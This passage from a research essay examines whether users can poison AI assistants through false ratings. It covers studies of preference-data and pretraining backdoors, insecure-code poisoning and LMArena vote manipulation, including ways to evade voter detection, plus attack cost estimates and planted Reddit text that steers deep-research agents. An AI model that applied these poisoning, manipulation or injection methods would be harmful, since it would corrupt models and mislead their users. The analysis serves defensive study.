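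None of the attacks did much harm to the model's general knowledge. Its score on a short version of a standard exam stayed around 60%, close to the 63.2% from before training. A provider that relied on such general tests would not notice anything wrong.

### Results in free text

Multiple-choice questions make an attack look more successful than it would be in a conversation, because they offer the false claim as an option. Suppose training raises the probability of a false sentence from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and the harmless alternative in the test has a probability of one in twenty thousand. The false sentence is then more probable than the alternative, so the attack counts as a success, even though a user who asked the question in a conversation would almost never see that sentence.

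The revised 2026 paper therefore includes open-ended questions, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer repeated the false claim or showed its influence. Few answers did, and the rate was only 16% even when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned.

Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers. The model had probably seen many insecure examples before, because programmers who ask for code like this want something that works, and code is often simpler without the check. This is more worrying than the results about the invented animal, because people copy code from assistants and run it.

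The researchers also used different training settings for the two kinds of test. For the open-ended questions, they trained more gently but went through the data three times instead of once, because the original settings risked making the model collapse. The gap between 65% and 16% therefore doesn't come only from how they asked the questions. But the open-ended results are closer to what users would experience, so they are the better basis for estimating the danger.

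### How far the results extend

The attack was far weaker with DPO, succeeding only 11% and 5% of the time, although the researchers used the same model and data and kept the settings as close as possible to those for KTO. They call the effects comparable to KTO's and conclude in the 2026 abstract that the vulnerability is "not loss-specific", but the numbers don't support this. Settings that suit KTO may not suit DPO, so an attacker might do better against a provider that had tuned DPO properly, but nobody has shown this for an attacker limited to ratings. Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned DPO with few examples, but their attacker could edit the prompts and choose which labels to reverse.

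The interactions were also simulated. A program assembled the prompts, answers and ratings into a training set, and no one rated answers on a live chatbot. Zephyr had already been trained on UltraFeedback, so the "honest" examples taught it little new. Those examples were also general questions unrelated to the attack. That is realistic if the attacker's subject is an invented animal, since nobody else will ask about it. But if the subject is Apple or the Federal Reserve, a real service would also collect honest ratings of true answers, which would work against the attack.

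*LLM Hypnosis* acknowledges that it tested only one model, a few false claims and a single security flaw, and that commercial providers may already filter out such ratings. The researchers contacted major providers about the problem but did not test any company's training process. Such a process also includes other reward signals, whereas the model in the KTO experiments learned only from the ratings.

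These limits leave a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. Ratings alone can change which of two claims a small model prefers and can make it write insecure code, even though the attacker never writes an answer. Users can therefore do harm even if they can only rate the model's answers, but this is weak evidence that they could make a commercial assistant spread an invented fact.

### Whether one person is enough

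According to the paper's abstract, "a single user" can persistently change a model for everyone. The experiments did not test this directly. The training examples did not include account names, so the 200 poisoned ratings could represent one person or 200. Whether a single user could do this depends on how many ratings a provider accepts from one account and how many of those it uses.

One person could certainly produce 200 ratings. If a prompt is equally likely to draw the false answer or the harmless one, that person can use every response, giving the false answer a thumbs up or the harmless one a thumbs down. At one attempt a minute, 200 ratings would take three hours and twenty minutes. The 5,000 ratings used in the larger open-ended test would take about 83 hours, or two working weeks, and the model trained on them made the false claim in only 16% of its answers.

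Those ratings then have to reach the training set. If a provider trains on a random one in a hundred of the ratings it receives, the attacker has to submit 20,000 to get 200 into the set. A provider that removes near-identical conversations might keep only a few of the attacker's, because their prompts are so similar. An account that rates every reply could also attract attention, because most users rate very few.

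The phrase "a single user" is therefore accurate if it means one person using a provider that doesn't limit ratings per account. If the provider accepted only five ratings from each account, that person would need 40 accounts to submit the 200 ratings and 1,000 accounts to submit the 5,000.

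## Whether the share or the number of false ratings matters

Suppose 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones are enough to change an assistant's answer, and the service then grows until it trains on a million honest ratings. If the attack's success depends on the poison share (false ratings as a fraction of all ratings), the attacker now needs about 10,000 false ratings, so a larger service is harder to attack. If success depends on the poison count (the number of false ratings), 100 are still enough, and a large service is hardly safer than a small one.

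### Evidence for the count

The strongest evidence that the number matters, rather than the share, comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each document began with an ordinary passage, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard amount of training text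 for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many of them the model had trained on.

Their last experiment is closer to preference tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions and answers so that it would refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. However, the added examples were all harmless instructions. The number of clean refusals always equalled the number of poisoned answers, so half of the examples with harmful requests were poisoned however much clean data was added.

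None of these experiments used ratings. Instead, the attacker wrote the text that the model learned to imitate. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training stages that turn a model into an assistant.

The dilution test by Hillel and colleagues did use simulated ratings. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, and the model chose the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice tests, far above the original 34%. Their main experiment on false news used twice as many poisoned examples and ten times the poison share, but its result was only about eight percentage points higher.

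The free-text results don't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. For invented animals and false news, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 did not change the model's answers. A larger test had some effect, but it raised both the number and the share, so either could explain the difference.

### Evidence for the share

*PoisonBench* tested an attacker who wants a model to mention a name such as Tesla. The attacker rewrites preferred answers to include the name and adds a trigger sentence to the prompts, and the model then trains on the comparisons with DPO. When the poison share rose from 0.01% to 5%, the frequency of the name rose along a regular curve. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the curve was

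log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla when the trigger is present, r is the poison share (0.01 for 1%) and the logarithm is natural. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The curve gives 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% with a share of 1%, 4.5% with 3% and 78% with 5%. Similar curves fitted most of the other combinations of model and name closely.

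In *PoisonBench*, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the frequency for Llama 3 only from 0.06% to 0.07%, which seems at odds with the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially alter a model. More importantly, the test used a single dataset of fixed size, so ten times the share was also ten times the count, and the same curve would appear if only the count mattered. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of poisoned preference data often reported a ratio and never varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr needed 5% of their dataset for their backdoor, or about 2,100 comparisons, but a dataset of another size may require either the same share or the same count.

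The share probably matters more when an attacker wants to damage a model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of a model's training text and measured how much worse it became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly

damage = C × (poison share)^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. They prove that under standard smoothness assumptions a would be 2, so that a tenth of the share would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of its training. The comparisons held the amount of training text constant, so the count again rose with the share. But it makes sense for the share to matter here, because every honest sentence helps to repair general damage.

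### What the theory requires of an attacker

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* calculates how many false comparisons an attacker must add to honest ones to make a model adopt a chosen behaviour. It assumes that the attacker knows all the data and the training method, and can find a pair of answers that differ in any way the attack requires. The models are also much simpler than a real assistant. For example, the reward model only adds up weighted features of an answer.

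In the simplest case, a number of false comparisons that is enough to poison the reward model is

(pull of the honest data against the target) / 0.28

rounded up. The pull measures how strongly the honest comparisons, together with a penalty that keeps the weights small, would move the reward model away from the weights the attacker wants. The most that one false comparison can pull in the other direction is 0.28. If the honest data grow a hundredfold and keep the same mix of subjects and opinions, their pull also grows about a hundredfold, and so does this number. If the honest data already favour the target, the attacker needs no false comparisons at all.

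This is an upper bound, so the attacker might succeed with fewer false ratings. For DPO, the paper also derives a lower bound, below which the attack must fail. That bound shrinks as the honest data grow and eventually drops below zero, where it no longer rules out any attack. The theory therefore shows that keeping the number of false ratings in pace with the honest data is enough for this powerful attacker, but not that it is necessary.

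The paper also finds that the further the target is from the original model's behaviour, the harder DPO is to poison compared with training that uses a reward model. This might help explain why DPO resisted the invented animal in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, although they compared DPO with KTO, not with a reward model.

### Honest ratings on the target

These results are compatible if honest ratings protect an answer only when they concern that answer or something similar. This is an inference that none of the experiments tested directly. Hillel and colleagues suggest part of it when they call clean feedback "largely orthogonal" to the attack, meaning that it pushes the model in unrelated directions. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is also consistent with it, because the clean data that grew a hundredfold did not concern harmful requests.

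The mathematics of DPO gives a reason to expect this. *DPOison-VL* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, gives each training example a score for how far it moves the preference that the attacker wants to reverse. To a first approximation, the overall movement depends on the sum of these scores over all examples, honest and false, divided by the number of examples. If the attacker's subject is the stock market, an honest rating of a pasta recipe has a score near zero and leaves the sum almost unchanged. It adds to the number of examples, so each training step moves the preference less on average. But the model also takes more steps to get through a larger dataset, which should roughly offset the smaller steps.

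Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) had made a similar argument about image generators in *Nightshade*. They reasoned that an attacker who wants to corrupt a model's idea of a dog has to outweigh only the clean pictures of dogs and related things, such as puppies and wolves. In a dataset of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the concepts each appeared in under 0.04% of the captions, so the dataset's size gave most concepts little protection.

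Research on AI agents that search for documents is a looser parallel because it involves no training. *FORGE* (2026) planted false documents for such agents to find. The attack's success depended on the share of retrieved documents that were planted, not on their absolute number. Two or three planted documents were enough when there was no competing evidence.

The effect of 50 false ratings shows how much the local numbers can matter. Suppose honest users give a film 3 stars on average, and the attacker's accounts give it 5. Or suppose 60% of honest users prefer answer A to answer B, and the attacker's accounts all vote for B:

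| Honest ratings of the target | False ratings as a share of the target's ratings | Film's average after the attack | Votes for answer A after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 3.01 stars | 59.7% |
| 10 | 83% | 4.67 stars | 10% |

Both rows have 50 false ratings, which is about 0.005% of the total if the service has a million ratings. Readers can't tell from either number which attack achieves nothing and which takes over the result. The rows differ in the false ratings' share of the ratings that address the target.

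### When clean data helps the attacker

A recent experiment complicates this account, because adding clean data on the same task made an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a second copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and it still answered Michael's ordinary questions in English. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the trained copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

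Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned data, so training tends to link the use of German to writing lists. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the German, so the model learns to treat the name as the cue. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect.

Clarke and colleagues still needed at least about 500 poisoned lists when there were 100,000 clean ones. The share also mattered. At very low shares, adding clean data weakened the effect again once there was less than one poisoned example per training step on average. They also cite an earlier study in which a similar hidden influence almost disappeared when just a quarter of the data was clean.

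The experiment used small models and written examples, so its result may not carry over to ratings. But it suggests that honest ratings have to match the attacker's cue as well as the subject to counter the attack. If fake accounts all pose as nurses and reward bad advice about a drug, honest ratings from other people who ask about the drug may not protect real nurses. Those ratings might even help the model learn to give the bad advice only to nurses.

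### Rare items and obscure questions

Recommender researchers often attack items that almost nobody has rated. *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023) used 50 fake profiles per attack and defined a long-tail item as one with no more than three interactions. If all 50 profiles rate such an item, at least 94% of its ratings are false. Lam and Riedl found that films with few ratings were the easiest to promote.

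An obscure question to an assistant resembles a long-tail item in a recommender. But a matrix-factorization recommender has no information about an unrated film, whereas a language model may have learned about an obscure company in pretraining. Such knowledge mostly prevailed in Hillel and colleagues' free-text tests, so an attacker can probably outvote real users on an obscure question more easily than change the assistant's answer to it.

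Honest ratings of related questions may also help counter false ones, and some subjects have many more related concepts than others. In the image data that Shan and colleagues examined, the word "sculpture" appeared in 0.032% of captions, but sculpture and its related concepts together accounted for 0.98%, about thirty times as much. For "anime", the figure rose only from 0.027% to 0.036%. An attacker would have the least honest data to overcome on an isolated subject like anime.

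On a service as large as ChatGPT, the share of all users or ratings that are fake can be misleading. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and has grown since. One percent of that number would be five million fake accounts, more than almost any attacker could run. There are fewer ratings than users, though. Suppose, using invented rating frequencies, that one user in a hundred rated one answer a week. The service would collect five million ratings a week, and an attacker would need about 50,000 to supply one percent of them. If one rating in a million concerned a particular small company, honest users would rate five answers about it each week. Fifty false ratings would then be 91% of that week's ratings about the company and 0.001% of all ratings.

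### An experiment to separate the explanations

A test would have to vary the number of honest ratings on the target separately from the number on other subjects. It could start with 100 false ratings of answers about one company, 100 honest ratings of answers about the same company and 9,900 honest ratings of answers on other subjects. The attacker should be able to do only what an ordinary user can, and the attack should work at this starting point, or there would be nothing to compare.

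The researchers would then train the same model on two altered datasets:

- In one, they would increase the honest ratings on other subjects a hundredfold, to 990,000. The poison share would fall from 1% to 0.01%. If the attack still worked, the overall share could not be what decides.
- In the other, they would keep 10,000 honest ratings but make 5,000 of them about the company. The poison share and the poison count would both stay the same. If the attack now failed, neither could be the whole explanation, and the honest ratings on the target would have made the difference.

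Hillel and colleagues have done something close to the first comparison, but only on multiple-choice questions. A convincing version would judge the model's answers in free text, repeat each run several times and cover KTO, DPO and training with a reward model. It would also have to check that any difference didn't come from training longer on a larger dataset. Further runs could replace the honest ratings about the company with ratings about its competitors, its industry and business in general, to measure how closely honest ratings must relate to the target to protect it.

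## What an attack costs and what it earns

Premise 3 is that the attacker gains more than the attack costs. The prices of false ratings for products and songs are known, and in a few cases so are the attackers' earnings. Nobody has published such figures for attacks on assistants, so any estimate has to start from the markets for fake reviews, listeners and accounts.

### Bought reviews on Amazon

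*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied about 1,500 products whose sellers bought five-star reviews on Amazon. The sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, offering a refund to anyone who bought the product and praised it. On an average day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups with roughly 16,000 members each, and sellers posted 568 requests a day in each group. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but they quickly reappeared.

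The reviewer pays for the product, posts the review and gets the money back. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, averaging $6.24. Because the purchase is real, Amazon labels the review as coming from a verified buyer. A rule that only buyers can rate therefore makes false ratings more expensive but doesn't prevent them.

The seller recovers much of the refund, since Amazon pays out the sale price minus its commission. The main cost is the product given away. Let P be the price and λ the gross margin, which is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. Sales tax takes a fraction t of the price, the payment service f and Amazon c. If the seller pays no extra commission to the reviewer, then

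cost of one review = P(1 − λ + t + f + c)

profit on one ordinary sale = P(λ − c)

Dividing the cost of a review by the profit on an ordinary sale gives the number of extra sales needed to pay for the review. He et al. put t at 6.56%, f at 2.9% and c at 8% for many kinds of product. A $25 product that costs $15 to make has a margin of 40%, so a review costs $19.37 and an ordinary sale earns $8. The seller breaks even after 2.4 extra sales, or 8.1 if the product costs $20 to make. Low-quality goods with a high margin are therefore the cheapest to promote.

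Soon after sellers began buying reviews, the number of new reviews a week roughly doubled, the weekly average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the products moved up in Amazon's search results and sold more. Ratings fell back within two to four weeks. Search position and sales stayed higher for more than a month, but sales dropped after the sellers stopped buying reviews. Amazon deleted about half of these products' reviews, but only after an average of more than 100 days, when the sellers had already profited.

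Sellers may advertise or cut prices while they buy reviews, so higher sales alone don't prove that the reviews worked. He et al. therefore studied a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the deletions did not get the usual boost in ratings, but were otherwise similar to products whose sellers bought reviews at other times. The comparison showed that fake reviews had a large effect on sales. Part of that effect presumably came from shoppers who read the reviews, not from Amazon's ranking. By contrast, only OpenAI sees a thumbs-up on a ChatGPT answer, so a false one gains the attacker nothing unless it changes the model.

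*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), a later study of the same trade, found that sellers bought only positive reviews. To attack a rival with a verified review, a seller would have to pay full price for the rival's product, and the customers the rival lost might go to another competitor instead. On an assistant, a thumbs-down costs no more than a thumbs-up, so only the risk of losing those customers to another competitor would discourage an attack.

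Fake reviews also carry a legal risk. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case in 2019 against a company that had bought Amazon reviews for a weight-loss supplement. A rule that took effect in October 2024 bans buying and selling fake reviews and lets the Commission seek civil penalties for knowing violations. The rule is about reviews published for other people to read, so it probably doesn't cover ratings that only an AI company sees.

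### Royalties from fake listeners

Streaming services pay royalties according to how often people play a song, so fake listeners can earn money without changing anyone's recommendations. Michael Smith of North Carolina did this for seven years. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), he bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs from an accomplice and used automated accounts to play them billions of times on services such as Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music.

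In 2017, Smith allegedly emailed himself a calculation of the scheme's earnings, according to Popular Science's *Man with AI song catalog ‘defrauds’ streaming services of $10 million*. With 1,040 accounts each playing about 636 songs a day, there would be 661,440 plays a day. At half a cent a play, the accounts would earn $3,307.20 a day. This is about $95 per account per month, several times the price of an ordinary subscription.

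The operation later grew. *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (WSOC TV, 2026) reports 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, about four times the daily rate in the email. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that the operation used up to 10,000 accounts at a time.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to The Music Network. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) announced the sentence that October. Prosecutors alleged that Smith put about $1.3 million onto the debit cards that paid for the accounts. The forfeited sum is roughly six times that, but Smith also had to pay for songs and helpers.

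Smith's fake accounts were so profitable because the services paid for every false play. AI companies don't pay anyone when a user likes an answer, so an attacker has to change the assistant first and then make money from what it tells other people.

### The price of a fake account

Many online services text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and a grey market sells numbers that pass this check. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from December 2025, introduced an index of these prices for more than 500 services. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are more expensive and buying one requires photo identification. Verifying an Amazon account cost an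 average of $0.12 worldwide.

Each price covers one verification attempt, which may fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If buyers had to pay for failed attempts too, at $0.26 per attempt, each successful verification would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and less than $0.30 from the second.

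An Amazon verification costs $0.12, while the review of the $25 product cost more than $19. Most of the difference is the cost of the purchase. Amazon sellers also recruit only reviewers with a history of reviews, which rules out new accounts. A free assistant requires no purchase, so a false rating of its answers could cost far less than a false review, at least until the provider starts checking account histories.

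### Votes on AI answers

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then reveals the names and uses the votes to calculate Bradley-Terry scores. A high rank attracts customers and investors, so developers have a reason to cheat. The votes are used to rank models, not train them, but preference tuning uses the same kind of judgement.

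Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked out how many false votes an attacker would need to change the ranking. The attacker first has to recognise the target model's answers. Asking the model who it is reveals its identity more than 90% of the time, but the leaderboard discards votes on conversations that mention a model's name. They therefore collected many answers to the same prompts from 22 models and trained a simple classifier on the words each model used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier recognised the target with more than 95% accuracy.

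They then simulated the attack on 1.67 million real votes. The attacker voted for the target whenever the classifier found it and otherwise didn't vote. The table gives three of the results:

| Model and change in rank | False votes | Prompts sent | False votes compared with the model's real votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 6.6% |
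| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 15.6% |

The attacker therefore needed false votes equal to only 0.04% of all votes on the site to move the target model into first place. But the attacker had to send about 65 prompts for every vote, because the site chooses from so many models that the target rarely appears. An account that looks at dozens of answers without voting is also easier to notice.

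Huang, Nasr and colleagues also designed a test for malicious voters. It calculates how likely an honest user would be to cast the same votes as the voter being tested, and flags voters whose records would be very rare among honest users. Suppose honest users choose the favourite in 70% of pairings. Only about 0.2% of them would choose the underdog at least eight times in ten, so a test that flags the rarest 1% would catch a voter who did. A voter who chose the underdog seven times in ten would narrowly pass, because 1.06% of honest users would choose it at least that often.

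This test caught attackers who always supported the target and voted at random on other models. An attacker could avoid it by following the public ranking when the target wasn't involved, which made most of their votes look normal. To catch such attackers, the site could publish a slightly false ranking and look for users whose votes followed its errors. Larger errors made the copying easier to detect but also made the public leaderboard less accurate.

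The researchers told Chatbot Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its staff on protections. At the time of the paper, the site said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. It already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote.

### Copies, prompts and votes for other models

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can do more than vote for the target. They tested three strategies on a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models.

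In strategic voting, the attacker votes on pairings that don't include the target. If the target is just behind a rival, a vote against the rival lowers the rival's score and helps the target pass it. In strategic prompting, the attacker votes honestly but asks questions in an area where the target does unusually well, such as a particular language. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place through prompts in Hungarian.

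Strategic nomination works by adding models to the leaderboard. If the target beats a weak model in 90% of pairings and its rival beats that model in only 60%, each added copy of the weak model gives the target more wins than it gives the rival.

| Strategy | Limit in the experiment | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Strategic prompting | 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
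| Strategic nomination | 10 copies of a model | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both limits | 45 places |

Nomination usually moved a model by one to seven places, and combining it with prompting raised only nine models by more than ten. Models just below a tight cluster of rivals were the easiest to move. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes, or 2% of the total. The share is similar in the result of Huang, Nasr and colleagues if one counts the prompts their attacker sent instead of the votes, since the 45,000 prompts for first place equalled 2.7% of the votes on the site.

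The number of manipulated votes needed to move a model grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, about 50 times as many as the test data, so an attack that took 2,000 false votes in the test data would take about 100,000 there. The share of false votes matters here because a leaderboard compares a fixed set of models, and each model gets more honest votes as the total grows.

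Fleisig and colleagues propose separate defences for each strategy. To counter strategic voting, a site could look for users whose votes consistently help one model, require verified accounts, and stop people from viewing many pairings without voting. To counter strategic prompting, it could group similar prompts and give each group equal weight, so that a large number of questions in Hungarian would count no more than any other group. To counter nomination, it could limit submissions of similar models or give less weight to wins by low-ranked models. Giving those wins less weight cut the largest gain from nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

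The grouping of prompts is the most relevant to assistants, because honest ratings of carefully chosen questions could shift what a model learns. Checking whether individual ratings were sincere would not catch this.

### A cost formula for attacks

Huang, Nasr and colleagues give a formula for the cost of an attack on a leaderboard:

cost = (N/m) × account price + N × action price + fixed cost

An attack that takes N actions, such as prompts or votes, needs N/m accounts, rounded up, where m is the number of actions one account can take without being blocked. On a site with no protections, one account is enough and each action costs almost nothing. That leaves only the fixed cost of collecting enough answers to train the classifier, which the researchers put at no more than $440.

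How much a protection adds to the cost depends on which part of the formula it raises. If the site required a phone number and allowed 20 prompts per account, the 45,000 prompts for first place would take 2,250 accounts, or $585 at $0.26 each. If the site rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new prompt and classifier every time, at about $2.20 a pair, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. The total would fall to about $1,500 if the attacker could reuse each prompt until the target model answered it and the site accepted a vote on it. A developer promoting its own model would avoid most of this expense, because it can recognise the model's answers from its own records or from a hidden watermark.

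The same formula gives a rough price for an attack on an assistant. Suppose the attacker wants 1,000 false ratings in the training data and can safely give five from each account. If the provider trains on every rating, this takes 200 accounts, which cost $52 at $0.26 each. If only 1% of ratings enter training, the attacker has to submit 100,000 ratings from 20,000 accounts, which cost $5,200.

The work of giving the ratings may cost more than the accounts. At one rating a minute and an invented wage of $5 an hour, the totals are:

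| | Every rating enters training | 1% of ratings enter training |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings submitted | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Accounts | 200 | 20,000 |
| Cost of accounts | $52 | $5,200 |
| Hours of work | 17 | 1,667 |
| Cost of work | $83 | $8,333 |
| Total | $135 | $13,533 |

Software could do the work for less, but it might also be easier to detect. The price of accounts could change the totals even more. At the Japanese price of $4.93 per account, the accounts alone would cost $986 in the first case and $98,600 in the second.

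The estimate leaves out several things:

- The Cambridge average covers all the services in the index. An assistant that accepts an email address would be cheaper to join, and one that asks for a passport would be much more expensive.
- Some verifications fail, and the provider may close accounts or discard their ratings before training.
- The attacker has to find prompts that produce the desired answer and test them, probably on another model.
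- A thousand ratings may not be enough. Even 5,000 had only a modest effect on the free-text answers of Hillel and colleagues' small model.
- The provider may retrain the model without the false ratings, so a lasting effect could require a new attack for each release.
- An attacker who is caught may face a lawsuit or prosecution.

Nearly all of these would raise the price, but the estimate suggests that the cost of accounts alone would not deter a company with an advertising budget. A larger obstacle is that the attacker doesn't know what effect the spending will have.

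### Paying for an uncertain result

An Amazon seller can buy one review, check the product's rank and decide whether to buy another. The seller refunds the reviewer's purchase only after the review appears, so little money is at risk at any time. Someone who attacks an assistant usually has to pay for all the accounts and ratings first and then wait months for the model to be updated. If the assistant's answers haven't changed by then, the attacker won't know why.

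The chance of failure raises the gain that an attacker needs to break even:

gain needed = cost of the attack / chance of success

If the $13,533 attack has a 5% chance of working, a success has to be worth about $271,000 for the attacker to break even. At 1%, it has to be worth about $1.35 million. Both probabilities are invented, because no public test on a commercial assistant gives a better figure. A small seller of kitchen goods would do better to buy reviews. A company whose customers each spend thousands of dollars might still take the risk, especially if a slight preference in a popular assistant's recommendations would bring it many customers.

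Some attackers could also accept a low chance of success because they need few victims. Hillel and colleagues made a model write insecure code by rewarding it for doing so, and a criminal might profit from a handful of companies that ran such code. But the criminal would have to find out which companies ran it, and the cost of the accounts doesn't measure how hard that would be.

Other attackers don't need a profit. The University of Cambridge researchers found that in the run-up to 61 national elections, the price of fake accounts rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. They suspect that political influence campaigns increased demand. A government or political movement might pay to change how an assistant describes a war or a candidate, and could count a small shift in tone as a success. Pranksters often spend even less, because volunteers use their own accounts and enjoy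 the work. The 4chan users who gave the CNN app one-star ratings didn't need to earn anything from it.

AI developers have the clearest commercial motive, but it gives them more reason to manipulate leaderboards than to poison a competitor's training data. A false vote on LMArena affects a public ranking that the developer can watch, whereas the benefit of poisoning would be delayed, uncertain and shared with the victim's other competitors.

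### Planting text on web pages

Many assistants now search the web before they answer, so a seller can influence them by putting favourable text on a page they are likely to read, rather than by rating their answers. Marketers call the legitimate version "generative engine optimization", after search engine optimization, the older practice of improving a website's position in search results.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested how little text an attack needs. They studied AI systems that run many searches and write a report with sources. For questions about related subjects, these systems often found the same few pages on sites that anyone can edit or comment on, such as Reddit. For each subject, the researchers added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the page that came up most often.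 They altered only the copy that the AI system received, not the live page.

Across three open-source systems, 22% to 37% of reports mentioned the invented name. When the altered page appeared in the search results, the figure was 38% to 51%. The attack required only one account, which would post the comment, and the attacker didn't need to know what people would ask or which model would answer.

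The result may not apply equally to commercial products. In reports from OpenAI's Deep Research, 0.4% of citations (three of 748) were to pages written by users, compared with 12.1% in reports from Google's equivalent. Zhang and colleagues could not test the full attack on either system without publishing false text on the live web. They also didn't test how long a planted comment would stay up before a moderator deleted it.

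Companies are already trying this. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators of a Reddit community about biohacking (using supplements and experimental drugs to improve the body) had banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies selling these products had been using the community to influence chatbots. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions about supplements and little-studied drugs, and one of the systems recommended an invented compound in 10% of its reports.

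Reddit has responded to such marketing. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes the site as one of the sources that chatbots cite most often. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit's detection tools remove nearly two million fake votes a day. That figure includes all fake votes, not only those meant to influence AI.

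OtterlyAI, which sells software for tracking how often AI systems mention a brand, built four Reddit communities for a 60-day experiment and generated artificial activity in them. The company's own account, *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026), reports that Reddit then removed all four for manipulating content. OtterlyAI lost 240 posts, 1,485 subscribers and the 474 citations by AI systems that the posts had earned, about two per post.

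Most sellers still get more for their money from planted text than from false ratings. The Cambridge researchers cite an earlier finding that about ten euros buys 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, or five cents each. A comment can affect an assistant as soon as a search engine indexes it, and the seller can check by asking the assistant a question. If the comment fails, the seller can rewrite it the same day. Even a ban shows the seller which method the site detected, whereas a provider can discard false ratings without telling anyone.

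False ratings have two advantages. Moderators and journalists can read a Reddit thread, but they can't see the ratings in OpenAI's training data. False ratings can also change the model itself, which affects answers it gives without searching the web, including their tone and the way it writes code. An attacker who wants to change those answers has fewer cheap alternatives than one who only wants the assistant to recommend a supplement.

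## How well fake users can be told from real ones

Premise 4 is that fake users can pass as real ones. A provider can look for them at three levels:

- A single rating can look false by itself, such as a thumbs up on an answer with an obvious error.
- An account can look false because of its history, for example if it disagrees with other users far more often than most people do.
- A group of accounts can look false even if each member seems ordinary, for example if fifty accounts praise the same obscure company in the same week.

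An attacker who hides well at one level may still be visible at another.

### Why a good detector flags honest users

Recall is the share of fakes that a detector catches, and precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fake, and a detector with 95% recall wrongly flags 2% of honest users. It flags 950 fakes and 1,980 honest users, so its precision is only 32%. If just 100 of the accounts are fake, the same detector flags 95 fakes and 1,998 honest users, and its precision falls to 4.5%.

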